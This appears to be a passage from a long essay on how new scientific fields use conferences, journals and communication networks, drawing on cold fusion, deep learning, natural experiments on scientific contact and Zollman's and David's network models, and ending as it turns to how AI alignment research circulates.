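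The journal came much later. According to *About Us* by the International Society for Condensed Matter Nuclear Science (ISCMNS), a physicist at the International Atomic Energy Agency advised researchers at the 2002 conference that promoting cold fusion would take a society with a good name, "a proper journal", and awards. Following this advice, they founded ISCMNS, whose name avoids the words "cold fusion", gave it gold and silver medals to award, and launched the *Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science*, in 2003 by the society's account.

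Outside interest in cold fusion revived after 2015, but the journal had little to do with it. Google funded about 12 projects with some 30 researchers, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect but thought the materials worth further study. Messinger and colleagues argue that Google's name made the subject respectable enough for other funders. The European Union gave two projects nearly €10 million between them, and ARPA-E, a US agency for early-stage energy research, gave about $10 million to eight. But ARPA-E insisted on "publication in top-tier journals", evidently because it wanted certification from journals outside the field.

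The conferences have not settled the basic question either. At the twenty-sixth, in May 2025, 136 people attended and twelve companies reported devices that produced 2 to 50 times the power put in, according to Zhang's summary, *第26届国际凝聚态核科学会议 (ICCF-26)介绍* (2025). A device that did this reliably would quickly convince sceptics, but Messinger and colleagues, who are sympathetic, accept that nobody has released a working prototype reactor.

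### Did the venues speed the fields up?

The histories don't support a simple rule that a conference followed by a journal speeds a field up.

| Field | Early meeting | More formal venue | Time between them | Journal of its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Meeting beside NIPS, December 2007 | ICLR, May 2013 | 5 years 5 months | None at first; used an existing journal | Central to machine learning |
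| Fairness in machine learning | NIPS workshop, December 2014 | FAT*, February 2018 | 3 years 2 months | None at first; published conference proceedings | Established specialty |
| Cybernetics | First Macy conference, 1946 | Sixth Macy conference, 1949, the first with published proceedings | 3 years | From 1961 | Ideas absorbed by other disciplines |
| Cold fusion | Workshop in Santa Fe, May 1989 | First international conference, March 1990 | 10 months | From 2003 | Little acceptance outside |

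Neither of the two thriving fields founded its own journal after its conference, but the other two fields did. Computer scientists treat a paper in a leading conference as a full publication, so ICLR and FAccT could certify work without a journal. In physics and chemistry, a conference paper counts for much less. Given these different customs, the comparison doesn't show that journals are harmful.

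Cold fusion researchers were also the quickest to set up a regular conference, and they had good reason to hurry because other venues were turning them away. Deep learning and fairness researchers could take longer because they already had workshops at NIPS, where anyone at the main conference might walk in. The two conferences they later founded gained credibility from ties to AISTATS, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the ACM. Cold fusion researchers could hardly have done the same, since the obvious hosts didn't want them.

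Co-authorship records offer a more direct check on what regular meetings can do. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, followed the networks of co-authors in seven successful fields, such as string theory and quantum computing, and in cold fusion. They found that the number of links grew according to a simple formula:

L = A × N^α

In the equation L = AN^α, L is the number of pairs who have written a paper together, N is the number of authors, and A and α are constants for each field. When N doubles, the average number of co-authors per author is multiplied by 2^(α−1), so it stays the same if α is 1 and the network gets denser if α is above 1. For cosmological inflation, the study of the universe's rapid early expansion, α was 1.38, so each doubling raised the average by about 30 percent. For cold fusion, α was 0.99, and the average did not rise.

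In the successful fields, separate clusters of authors eventually merged until chains of co-authorship connected most of the field. This never happened in cold fusion, although 1,637 authors had published on it by 2005. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, estimated how many authors nine fields had when they became connected. Eight had fewer than 1,637, including string theory with 915 and quantum computing with 171, so a lack of authors was not what kept cold fusion from connecting.

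Fifteen years of international conferences did not join cold fusion researchers into one collaboration network. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that this was because the field never had a solid experiment or concept to share. The collaboration network in quantum computing also did not start to become denser until around 1995, after researchers found powerful quantum algorithms. On this account, conferences help researchers collaborate once they have a working experiment or concept, but can't provide one.

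The thin network has other possible explanations. Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, admitted in 2017 that he and his colleagues had concealed results from one another in the hope of fame or money, much as the laser laboratories that Collins studied were guarded with one another. Bettencourt and Kaiser also suggest that postdoctoral researchers do much to connect a field because they change laboratories every few years. A field that mainstream departments shun will have few of them, so the thin network may be partly a result of exclusion. The study includes only one rejected field, so it cannot separate these explanations. Bettencourt and Kaiser consider a connected network probably necessary for a field to succeed, but not sufficient.

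### The fields without histories

Histories of venues have the same selection problem as Mullins's stages, since people mostly write about fields that survived, and this makes venues look more effective than they are. Suppose half of 200 new specialties set up a workshop immediately. The workshops have no effect, so ten specialties survive in each half. The ten survivors without a workshop will set up some kind of venue once they are large enough. A historian who later studies only the 20 survivors will find a venue in every one and miss the 90 specialties that had a workshop but didn't survive.

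Cybernetics and cold fusion show that a field can have celebrated conferences, or decades of them, and still not become an accepted discipline. Adding them to the comparison helps only a little, because both are famous, and a typical failure is more likely to be a workshop that ran twice before its organisers moved on. The four fields were also picked for their different outcomes, so they cannot show how often a new venue succeeds.

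Research on cold fusion has lasted longer than research on notorious failures usually does. Polywater, which Ackermann also studied, was a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Publications on it peaked at 132 in 1970 and fell to 5 in 1974, the last year in Ackermann's count. Cold fusion still had 65 publications four years after its peak, about a fifth of the peak number, compared with 4 percent for polywater. Regular conferences may have helped cold fusion last, but so may its promise of cheap energy and its rich backers. A Toyota subsidiary built Pons and Fleischmann a laboratory in France, and Goodstein reports that the Japanese trade ministry committed $30 million over four years to research that included cold fusion.

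*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) reduced the selection problem by using a computer to sort more than 189,000 articles into fields based on similar content, instead of choosing well-known successes in advance. The same change from scattered clusters to one large connected network appeared across many fields of different sizes. This makes it less likely that Bettencourt and Kaiser's pattern came from their choice of examples. But this method can only find topics that produced enough papers to form a group, and the study did not compare fields with and without workshops.

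The histories show which steps are possible. A free afternoon meeting can lead to a major conference within six years, and a one-day workshop can do so in a little over three. But the histories can't show how much either field owed to its venue. If Bengio and LeCun had never founded ICLR, researchers could have sent the same papers to NIPS and ICML, which had both already hosted deep learning workshops.

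## Natural and field experiments on scientific contact

A venue's contribution to research is hard to measure because people who have more contact with colleagues usually differ in other ways from people who have less. Those who go to a conference have written something to present and found the money to travel. They are probably more active than those who stay at home and would write more joint papers anyway. Some go to meet a person they already plan to work with. The acknowledgements study of political scientists had the same problem.

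In a field experiment on scientific contact, organisers draw lots to decide who meets whom, so the people who meet will on average resemble those who don't. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a storm or a war, determines who meets. Such events rarely produce groups as comparable as a lottery would, so economists usually use difference-in-differences. They measure how the affected group changed, then subtract the change in a similar group that the event did not affect.

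For example, suppose 14 percent of the participants in an annual conference usually write a later paper with another participant, and the figure falls to 13 percent in a year when a storm stops the conference. If the figure for a similar conference rises from 10 to 11 percent that year, the estimated effect of the storm is a fall of 2 percentage points, not 1. The method assumes that the two figures would have changed by the same amount without the storm.

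Five studies of scientific contact make comparisons of this kind.

| Event | Group with changed contact | Comparison group | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurricane stops a conference, 2012 | Political scientists on its programme | Participants in earlier years and in a similar conference | 17,467 academics |
| A lottery assigns researchers to rooms, 2012 | Pairs in the same room | Pairs in different rooms on the same night | 402 participants, 26,664 pairs |
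| War and a boycott divide scientists after 1914 | Scientists in fields that relied on leading research from enemy countries | Scientists in fields that relied on leading research from home | 8,734 scientists |
| Universities join a computer network, 1981–1991 | Pairs of universities that had both joined | Pairs in which at least one had not | 270 universities, 36,315 pairs |
| Star scientists die while still active, 1975–2003 | Subfields that lost a star | Similar subfields whose star was still alive | 3,076 and 31,142 subfields |

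### Meetings

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so researchers could work out who would have met. Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, compared the meeting with that of the Midwest Political Science Association, which has almost the same format and takes place in April, months before the storm. They found that the cancellation made people on the APSA programme 16 percent less likely to write a paper with one another. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, they would have expected 624 joint papers but found 548.

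An earlier version, Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017), estimated the fall at 18 percent and broke it down by type of pair. The chance of writing with someone from another institution fell by 22 percent, but there was no clear change for colleagues at the same institution, who had other chances to talk. The missing collaborations were mostly between people who had not written together before and whose papers were in the same broad conference theme. Sharing a session made no detectable difference, perhaps because people on the same panel already knew one another's work.

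It is less clear whether the cancellation reduced the amount of research. People on the programme published about as many papers as they would have otherwise, and weak evidence suggests that they found co-authors elsewhere. However, their joint papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. A conference may help people find better partners, or help partners improve a paper they have already begun.

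The study also depends on a single cancelled meeting, so anything else unusual about APSA in 2012 could distort the result. One possible distortion was a campaign to boycott the meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages. Only 30 of the 1,109 academics who signed a petition registered for New Orleans. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the others had gone to the Midwest meeting instead, which would have spoiled the comparison.

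At Harvard Medical School in early 2012, anyone who wanted to apply for a set of $50,000 grants in medical imaging had to attend one of three evening meetings. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people. Half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Sharing a room for those 90 minutes raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together from 0.16 to 0.28 percent, an increase of about 75 percent.

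This large percentage increase comes from very few people. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about eleven would have done so without the session, so the effect is about eight pairs. Slides from the Innovation Growth Lab give a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent for the increase. The result is significant at the 5 percent level in some statistical models and only at the 10 percent level in others.

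The sessions may also have changed who worked together without creating any extra collaborations. A quarter of all the pairs shared a room. If sharing a room made no difference, about 13 of the 52 pairs who applied together would have come from the same room. The actual number was 19, which could mean that six pairs formed within a room instead of across rooms. Boudreau and colleagues think few participants gave up one partner for another, because joint applications were rare and participants could join as many as they liked. But people have limited time, so some may still have done so.

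A few weeks before the deadline, every participant received a booklet with everyone's contact details and poster. Pairs who had been in different rooms therefore had much the same written information as pairs who had met, but they still applied together less often. Collins's laser laboratories had also needed more than knowledge of who else was in the field. A directory of members is easy for a new field to produce, but it is probably a poor substitute for introductions.

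Other studies have found similar results. *Connections in academia*, a work in progress presented in 2024 and 2025, uses the random assignment of researchers to Italy's national evaluation committees. Pairs who served on the same committee were 44 percent more likely to collaborate. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) found that attending the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of scientific meetings, helped researchers start new collaborations and continue old ones. Junior researchers benefited more than senior ones. Because researchers chose whether to attend, this result depends more on statistical adjustment than the Italian one.

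The best evidence on whether scientists have to meet in person comes from Scialogs, small conferences that aim to start new collaborations. Northwestern Engineering's *Are Conferences Worth the Time and Money* (2022) describes a study by Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and others, who found that interaction in assigned sessions predicted later collaboration at both in-person and online conferences. They then added data from the American Physical Society, whose March meeting draws about 10,000 people. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025) reports that online and in-person meetings of similar size were about equally good at forming teams, but that the 50-person Scialogs did much better than the large physics meetings.

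This is encouraging for a field whose members live far apart, but the meetings were not randomly assigned to be online. An algorithm also chose the Scialog sessions, partly based on participants' interests and whom they already knew. The advantage of small meetings is easier to explain, because someone who talks to 25 people has met half of a 50-person conference but only 0.25 percent of a meeting of 10,000. The two series differ in many other ways, though, including why people attend, so size may not account for the whole gap.

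### Communication at a distance

Researchers also learn from people they never meet, through journals, letters and email. The First World War cut many links between scientists at once. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries organised a boycott of scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers.

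Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how the loss of scientific contact during the First World War affected research output by comparing fields that had relied heavily on enemy research with fields that had not. American biochemistry had relied on it because Germany led the subject. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to the most important research went to work from the Central Powers, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals than they would have if their output had changed as the biologists' did.

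Citations to new work from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to new work from home, but citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately. The most likely explanation is that scientists didn't know about the new work, because if they had been refusing to cite their enemies, they should have stopped citing the older papers too. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, even when Iaria and colleagues left out chemistry, where research on poison gas might have explained the difference.

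The main weakness of the comparison is that war disrupts science in many ways besides delaying the post. The researchers checked about 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at an unusual rate. The result held when they excluded chemists, accounted for each country's war deaths, and looked only at fields within the United States, where there was no fighting. These checks make a loss of knowledge the best explanation, but they can't separate the effect of missing journals from that of missing conferences or letters, because all three happened together.

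Access to the very best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on foreign papers in the most-cited 1 percent saw at least twice the decline of those who had relied on the top 3 percent. A new field might therefore gain more from a channel that reliably carries its few most important results than from one that carries everything. But the study doesn't show that more communication is always better. Iaria and colleagues point out that divergence in research isn't necessarily bad for science, and in some simulated networks scientists do better with fewer links.

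Bitnet, an early computer network, made communication between universities easier in the 1980s by giving them email and a way to exchange data files. Three American universities and colleges had joined by the end of 1981, and 225 by 1990. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, counted papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals over this period. Once both universities in a pair had joined, the pair was about 40 percent more likely to produce a joint paper in a given year. Most pairs never wrote anything together, so this amounts to about one more collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 pairs.

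Universities chose when to join the network, and an ambitious department might have acquired email and new collaborators at about the same time without one causing the other. The timing makes this explanation less likely. Collaboration did not rise before both universities had joined, and it rose most two or three years afterwards. There was no increase when only one had joined, as we would expect if email was responsible, since it could only reach people on the network. Agrawal and Goldfarb still acknowledge that they had no outside influence on joining that would settle the matter.

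Universities in the middle of the rankings benefited most. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133 percent, with the largest increase between universities close to each other, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Email seems to have worked best for people who could also meet. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many involved researchers who had once been at the same institution, often as professor and student. This fits Collins's finding that most links between laser laboratories were older than the laser.

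Email can also help new groups to form. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities took out substantially more patents after Bitnet arrived, mainly through new teams. A fuller abstract of the paper reports no effect on company inventors without university connections, which suggests that the increase was not just part of a general boom in patenting. The engineering study can't show a similar gain in output because the seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so more joint papers meant fewer from single universities.

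### Eminent insiders and newcomers

Close contact can also discourage people outside the group. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still doing research, half of them aged 61 or younger.

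They first had to define each star's field without using co-authorship or citations, because they wanted to study both. For each paper from the star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, they used the medical database PubMed to find other papers on the same subject, and they treated each set of related papers as a small subfield. They then matched each subfield with subfields of living stars, using papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations.

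After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while other researchers published 8.6 percent more. Co-authors had produced only about 11 percent of the papers, so a subfield that would have had 100 papers lost about 2 of theirs and gained nearly 8 from others. The estimated overall increase was about 5 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Star scientists seem to affect who works on a subject more than how much work is done on it.

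The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. The newcomers' papers dealt with central questions in the subfield, but the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work within it, which suggests that the newcomers were bringing in ideas from elsewhere.

Fewer than 1 percent of the stars sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, which makes it less likely that they kept rivals out by blocking their grants and papers. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since newcomers mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. A star's co-authors could still keep newcomers out after the death. Fewer newcomers entered where the co-authors formed a tight-knit network or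 held positions of influence over funding or publication, though the researchers call the evidence on tight-knit networks suggestive.

Insiders can exclude outsiders without intending to. If much of a group's know-how is tacit, outsiders will find the subject hard to enter even if every member is welcoming. Outsiders may also reasonably decide that a brilliant scientist with a large laboratory will solve the best problems first. In either case, the field can lose good ideas even if nobody rejects a paper.

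The study doesn't show that science as a whole would be better off without stars. The newcomers left other subjects to work in these subfields, and nobody counted the papers they would otherwise have written. A star may also have made the subfield worth entering, as Delbrück did for phage research. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, which has very small teams, or particle physics, which has very large ones.

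### What carries over to a new field's venues

The safest lesson for a new field is that meetings help people with related interests find each other, especially if they work at different institutions. The effect of one meeting is likely to be small. If a workshop divides 100 people among four rooms of 25, 1,200 pairs share a room. At the rates in the Harvard experiment, that would lead to between one and two extra joint grant applications. The effect might be larger in a specialty, because its members have more in common than a crowd of medical researchers, or smaller, because in a field of two hundred people many of the useful introductions have already happened.

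Workshop organisers could test whether contact leads to collaboration by assigning participants to rooms at random, as at Harvard, and later checking who wrote papers together. This would cost almost nothing, but a single workshop would produce too few joint papers to detect an effect, so several workshops would have to use the same procedure and pool their results.

A meeting's effect on a field depends on who attends as well as how many. Campos and colleagues found that the APSA meeting seemed to make the co-authorship network less clustered, because it connected people from different groups. A workshop that invites the same small group every year could instead produce the kind of tight-knit network that newcomers avoided after a star scientist's death. Both kinds of meeting would lead to joint papers, so counting papers would not distinguish them. A better measure for a new field might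 be how many first-time participants later publish in it without an established member as co-author.

These five studies took place in fields that already had journals, university posts and accepted methods. Political scientists who missed one conference could go to another the next spring. In a new field, the first workshop may be the only place where some members can meet, so its effect could be much larger. It could also be close to zero if the field has no result or method to build on, as Bettencourt and Kaiser argued about cold fusion. None of the studies followed a field from its beginning, so they don't show which is more likely.

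These experiments also do not measure whether the research was right. Joint papers, grant applications and citations count equally whether a claim is true or false. If a storm had stopped a cold fusion conference, for example, it would probably also have prevented some joint papers. Citations are a poor guide to whether a claim is true in a small field where most of the people citing a paper know its author.

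## Mathematical models of communication among researchers

In a mathematical model, unlike in a field experiment, the modeller decides which theory is true and can count how often a community of simulated researchers finds it. Surprisingly, in one such model, researchers who see less of one another's work sometimes reach the truth more often.

### Zollman's model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied it to science. A group of medical researchers have an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that could be better or worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Every round then has the same steps:

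1. Researchers use the new treatment if their belief is above 0.5, and the old one otherwise.
2. Those who use the new treatment try it on a fixed number of patients and count the successes.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, but nobody else's.
4. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

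Results with the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one, so if everyone goes back to the old treatment, the group permanently abandons the new one, even if it was better.

The network determines who counts as a neighbour. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. In a ring, each person sees only the results of the two people next to them. In a star, one person at the hub exchanges results with all the others, who have no links among themselves. With six people, a complete network has 15 links, a ring has 6 and a star has 5.

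### One round by hand

Suppose the old treatment works 50 percent of the time and the new one works 60 percent of the time, but researchers know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 60 or 40 percent. Each researcher who tries the new treatment gives it to ten patients. The chance of exactly k successes is C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of ten. Adding this up for k from 0 to 4 gives 0.166, so about 17 percent of the time the new treatment will succeed with four patients or fewer and look worse than the old one.

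Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the belief divided by one minus the belief. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Four successes and six failures therefore multiply the odds by 1/1.5², or about 0.44, while five of each leave them unchanged.

Six researchers, A to F, sit in that order around a ring. Only A and D believe in the new treatment enough to try it. A has bad luck and gets only four successes, and D gets five.

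| Researcher | Belief before | Belief after, complete network | Belief after, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the complete network, everyone sees A's bad run at once, all six beliefs end up below 0.5, and nobody ever tries the new treatment again. In the ring, A's results reach only B and F. D keeps using the new treatment, and if the next ten patients include six successes, which is the average, C and E will also switch to it.

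In a star network, the outcome depends on who is at the hub. If the hub is A, everyone sees the bad run and abandons the new treatment. If the hub is B, who uses the old treatment and has no results to pass on, D never hears about A's patients and continues using the new treatment.

The ring also delays good news. If A had seen eight successes instead of four, all six members of the complete network would use the new treatment in the next round, but in the ring C and E would not have heard about A's result.

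### Speed against reliability

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each network and found the same trade-off. Researchers in the ring settled on the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. The wheel, a ring in which one member also has links to everyone else, fell in between. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people. Groups with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks were so sparse that removing any link would have split the group in two.

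After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a complete network of six as in the most reliable six-person network. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. Its members had seen the same evidence, so their beliefs were closer to the point where they would switch.

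Bala and Goyal had shown that an infinitely long line of researchers always finds the better option, under mild assumptions, but can fail if everyone also watches a small "royal family". Zollman's results suggest that the danger comes from the number of links rather than the prominence of a few people, because inequality in how many links people had was not correlated with reliability. By this reasoning, a journal or forum that a whole field reads can make the field less reliable, because it brings a sparse network close to a complete one for whatever results it carries, including those that are misleading by chance.

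### The narrow range

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the effect needs quite special conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percent when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared once that rate reached 52.5 percent.

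This is because bad runs become rare. A batch of 1,000 trials will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time if the true rate is 50.1 percent, but only about 5 percent of the time if it is 52.5 percent. Ten trials of the 60 percent treatment in the worked example are about as informative as 1,000 trials of a 51 percent treatment, so the ring would probably also have only a small advantage there in a group of ten.

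Larger groups also benefit less from the ring, because they collect more data. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1 percent, researchers in the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 percent of simulations, and those in the ring found it in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. Switching 1,000 such communities to a ring would prevent about nine wrong answers, but reaching an answer would take about a hundred times as long on average.

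Less contact therefore helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the two methods are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues never found that more contact helped in this model. In a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they do so often enough, the complete network does better.

In a preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they concluded more cautiously that the results should lower our confidence in the effect to some degree, because nobody knows which real communities match which model settings.

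A young specialty could well be in the narrow range, with few members, small studies and methods that are hard to tell apart. But ignoring data would hurt such a field most, and it has other ways to avoid giving up too early. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest higher standards of evidence, or more stubborn researchers who keep investigating an unpopular theory. In the worked example, if D had agreed in advance to treat ten more patients whatever happened, six successes would have cancelled A's bad run. Both A and D would have gone back to the new treatment, and the complete network would have kept its speed.

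Later work has mostly accepted this. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared the number of links with other influences, such as community size and the strength of people's initial beliefs. They found that reducing contact is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. Wu and O'Connor (2021) point out that any means of keeping several theories under consideration can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one. Zollman's (2025) survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that a diversity of approaches matters mainly for difficult problems. It also cites laboratory experiments in which groups searched for good solutions to a problem. Limiting what members could see sometimes helped the group because members tried more varied solutions.

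### David's model of opinion

Whereas the researchers in Zollman's model exchange data, those in the economist Paul David's model of an invisible college exchange opinions on whether a scientific claim is reliable. *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (David, 1997) assumes that experiments are often too ambiguous to settle the matter, so researchers are influenced by what their colleagues already believe. David quotes an explanation, attributed to the physicist E. O. Lawrence, of why measurements tend to agree: an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value looks for errors until the result comes close to it, and then stops.

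Reputation gives researchers another reason to conform. David ranks four outcomes from best to worst: being right alone, right with the crowd, wrong with the crowd, and wrong alone. Suppose they are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 points, and let p be the probability that the whole field eventually sides with the local majority. Agreeing with the majority yields 6p + 3(1 − p) points on average and disagreeing yields 10(1 − p), so agreeing is better if p is above 7/13, or about 54 percent. Researchers estimate p from the opinions of the colleagues they know, so even a slim local majority is enough to make them conform. If being right alone were worth 21 points, they would conform only when more than 75 percent of their colleagues agreed.

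David then simplifies this behaviour into what probability theorists call the voter model. At random moments, each researcher copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour in their local network, so the probability of adopting an opinion equals the share of neighbours who hold it. Because local networks overlap, opinions can spread through the whole college.

If the college has a fixed membership and everyone has the same number of neighbours, it eventually becomes unanimous. The probability that it settles on a given opinion equals the share of members who held that opinion at the start. Suppose 60 of 200 researchers initially accept a claim. When two neighbours disagree, each is equally likely to copy the other, so the expected share who accept the claim stays at 30 percent. Since the actual share must end at either 0 or 100 percent, the college has a 30 percent chance of agreeing that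 the claim is reliable, whether or not it is true.

Agreement among the members of such a college is therefore no evidence that they are right. David argues that science is still more than a matter of convention, because people who rely on false claims run into trouble more often, and each failure may lead someone to express doubt. Over the long run this tends to weed out false claims, provided the doubts last long enough to spread. Small groups of dissenters can help by protecting one another from the pressure to conform.

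*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) combines the two approaches. The researchers in its model learn from evidence, as in Zollman's model, but also prefer to act as their neighbours do. Their community can end up permanently divided in both belief and practice.

### Openness to colleagues and to newcomers

The sociologist Robert Merton argued that science depends on norms such as sharing results openly. David uses the voter model to separate two kinds of openness. Open communication among existing members mainly affects how well an invisible college works in the short run, because members agree sooner when they consult one another more often. Openness to newcomers from different backgrounds matters more in the long run, because they can bring back opinions the college has lost.

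An invisible college may never settle anything if newcomers with randomly distributed opinions arrive faster than members consult one another. A specialty on the steep part of Crane's growth curve could be in this position. It could restore agreement by admitting only people who already share the majority view, but it would then have fewer people likely to notice when the majority is wrong. David suggests faster communication, which lets a field grow quickly and still reach agreement.

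He also explains why selfish researchers would share anything. Suppose two rivals have each solved half of a problem, and whoever publishes the full solution first gets the credit. If they will never deal with each other again, each does better by keeping quiet, although both then lose time. If they expect to meet the same situation repeatedly, sharing can benefit them, because anyone who withholds results can expect the other to do the same later. In a larger group, members can exclude people who trade the group's secrets elsewhere without sharing everything they know.

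Exclusion works best in small groups, where leaks are easier to trace. A shared norm of openness helps because people are more willing to start sharing if they expect others to do the same. But this mechanism supports openness within a circle of colleagues and gives them a reason to keep the circle small. It doesn't explain why they would welcome strangers, so a field that wants newcomers probably has to make a separate effort to attract them.

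### Different kinds of message

Researchers share evidence in Zollman's model and verdicts in David's. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a model in which they can share either. Simulated chemists compare two old theories of combustion. In the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance from the solid, which should lose mass. In the oxygen theory, the solid takes up a substance and should gain mass. Both predict the same uptake of gas.

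In one experiment, the solid really gained mass, but eight agents observed only the gas and eight observed only the mass. When they shared only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. This helped because the mass observers' support reflected evidence that the gas observers couldn't see. In the voter model, by contrast, an agent's opinion may reflect only earlier opinions. This suggests that venues should circulate researchers' overall judgements along with their results, but ask them to explain what each judgement is based on.

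In Zollman's model, researchers can identify the better treatment from their success counts if they collect enough data. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) drops this assumption. In its 2,301 simulations, researchers built theories from data they gathered themselves, mostly in areas where their theories already worked well. They could see how well a theory fitted the data collected so far, but not how well it fitted the world. They systematically overestimated their theories, and did so more when they preferred to copy theories that looked successful. Copying eliminated poor theories efficiently but also narrowed the search, so the community missed better ones. When the researchers adjusted whom they copied to make their theories look as good as possible, the theories became worse. Collecting more data protects a complete network in Zollman's model, but it may not help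 much if everyone collects data in the same areas.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) found a similar narrowing in communities of 100 AI agents choosing among 114 papers. Communities selected an average of 75 different papers when agents worked independently and 53 when they received social information. Agents with social information also made about 17 percent fewer selections in total, which may explain part of the drop. Their choices were more concentrated on a few papers.

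### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out prestige. Louis and Dubova did so deliberately, to isolate the effect of apparent success, and David gives every neighbour's opinion equal weight. In a real field, a series of poor results from a famous researcher would probably discourage more people than the same results from a student. Influence can also be unequal without fame. Zollman's 2025 survey describes two experiments in which groups' estimates leaned towards the initial guesses of their best-connected members.

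A sparse network protects an unpopular method only if funding also comes from several sources. In the ring, D can keep testing the new treatment because trials are free and nobody else has to approve them. If all six researchers depended on one funder who had seen A's results, the funder could stop D's work even though D had never heard of those results.

The models also treat a result as a number that any neighbour can read and use. David emphasises tacit knowledge when he explains why researchers need local networks, but the messages in his voter model contain only a verdict. In Collins's laser study, a laboratory could build what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and still fail to make it work. If A's patients did badly because A had not yet learned to give the treatment, everyone who updated on the result would draw the wrong conclusion about the treatment. More contact might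 then help, because a visitor could notice what A was doing wrong.

Finally, the researchers in Zollman's model all agree on what counts as a success. Cold fusion researchers counted unexplained heat as evidence of fusion, while many physicists thought that the absence of deadly radiation ruled it out. Two such groups could share all their data and still come to disagree more, because one would record a success where the other recorded a failure.

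## How alignment research circulates, and who works with whom

AI alignment researchers have had the internet from the start, so they never needed anyone to print and mail their drafts. In the early 2000s, the few people interested in the subject wrote to mailing lists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's SL4. In 2009 Yudkowsky, who had helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong, a public web forum about how to reason well. AI was one of its main subjects, but the technical work was mixed in with essays on psychology and philosophy.

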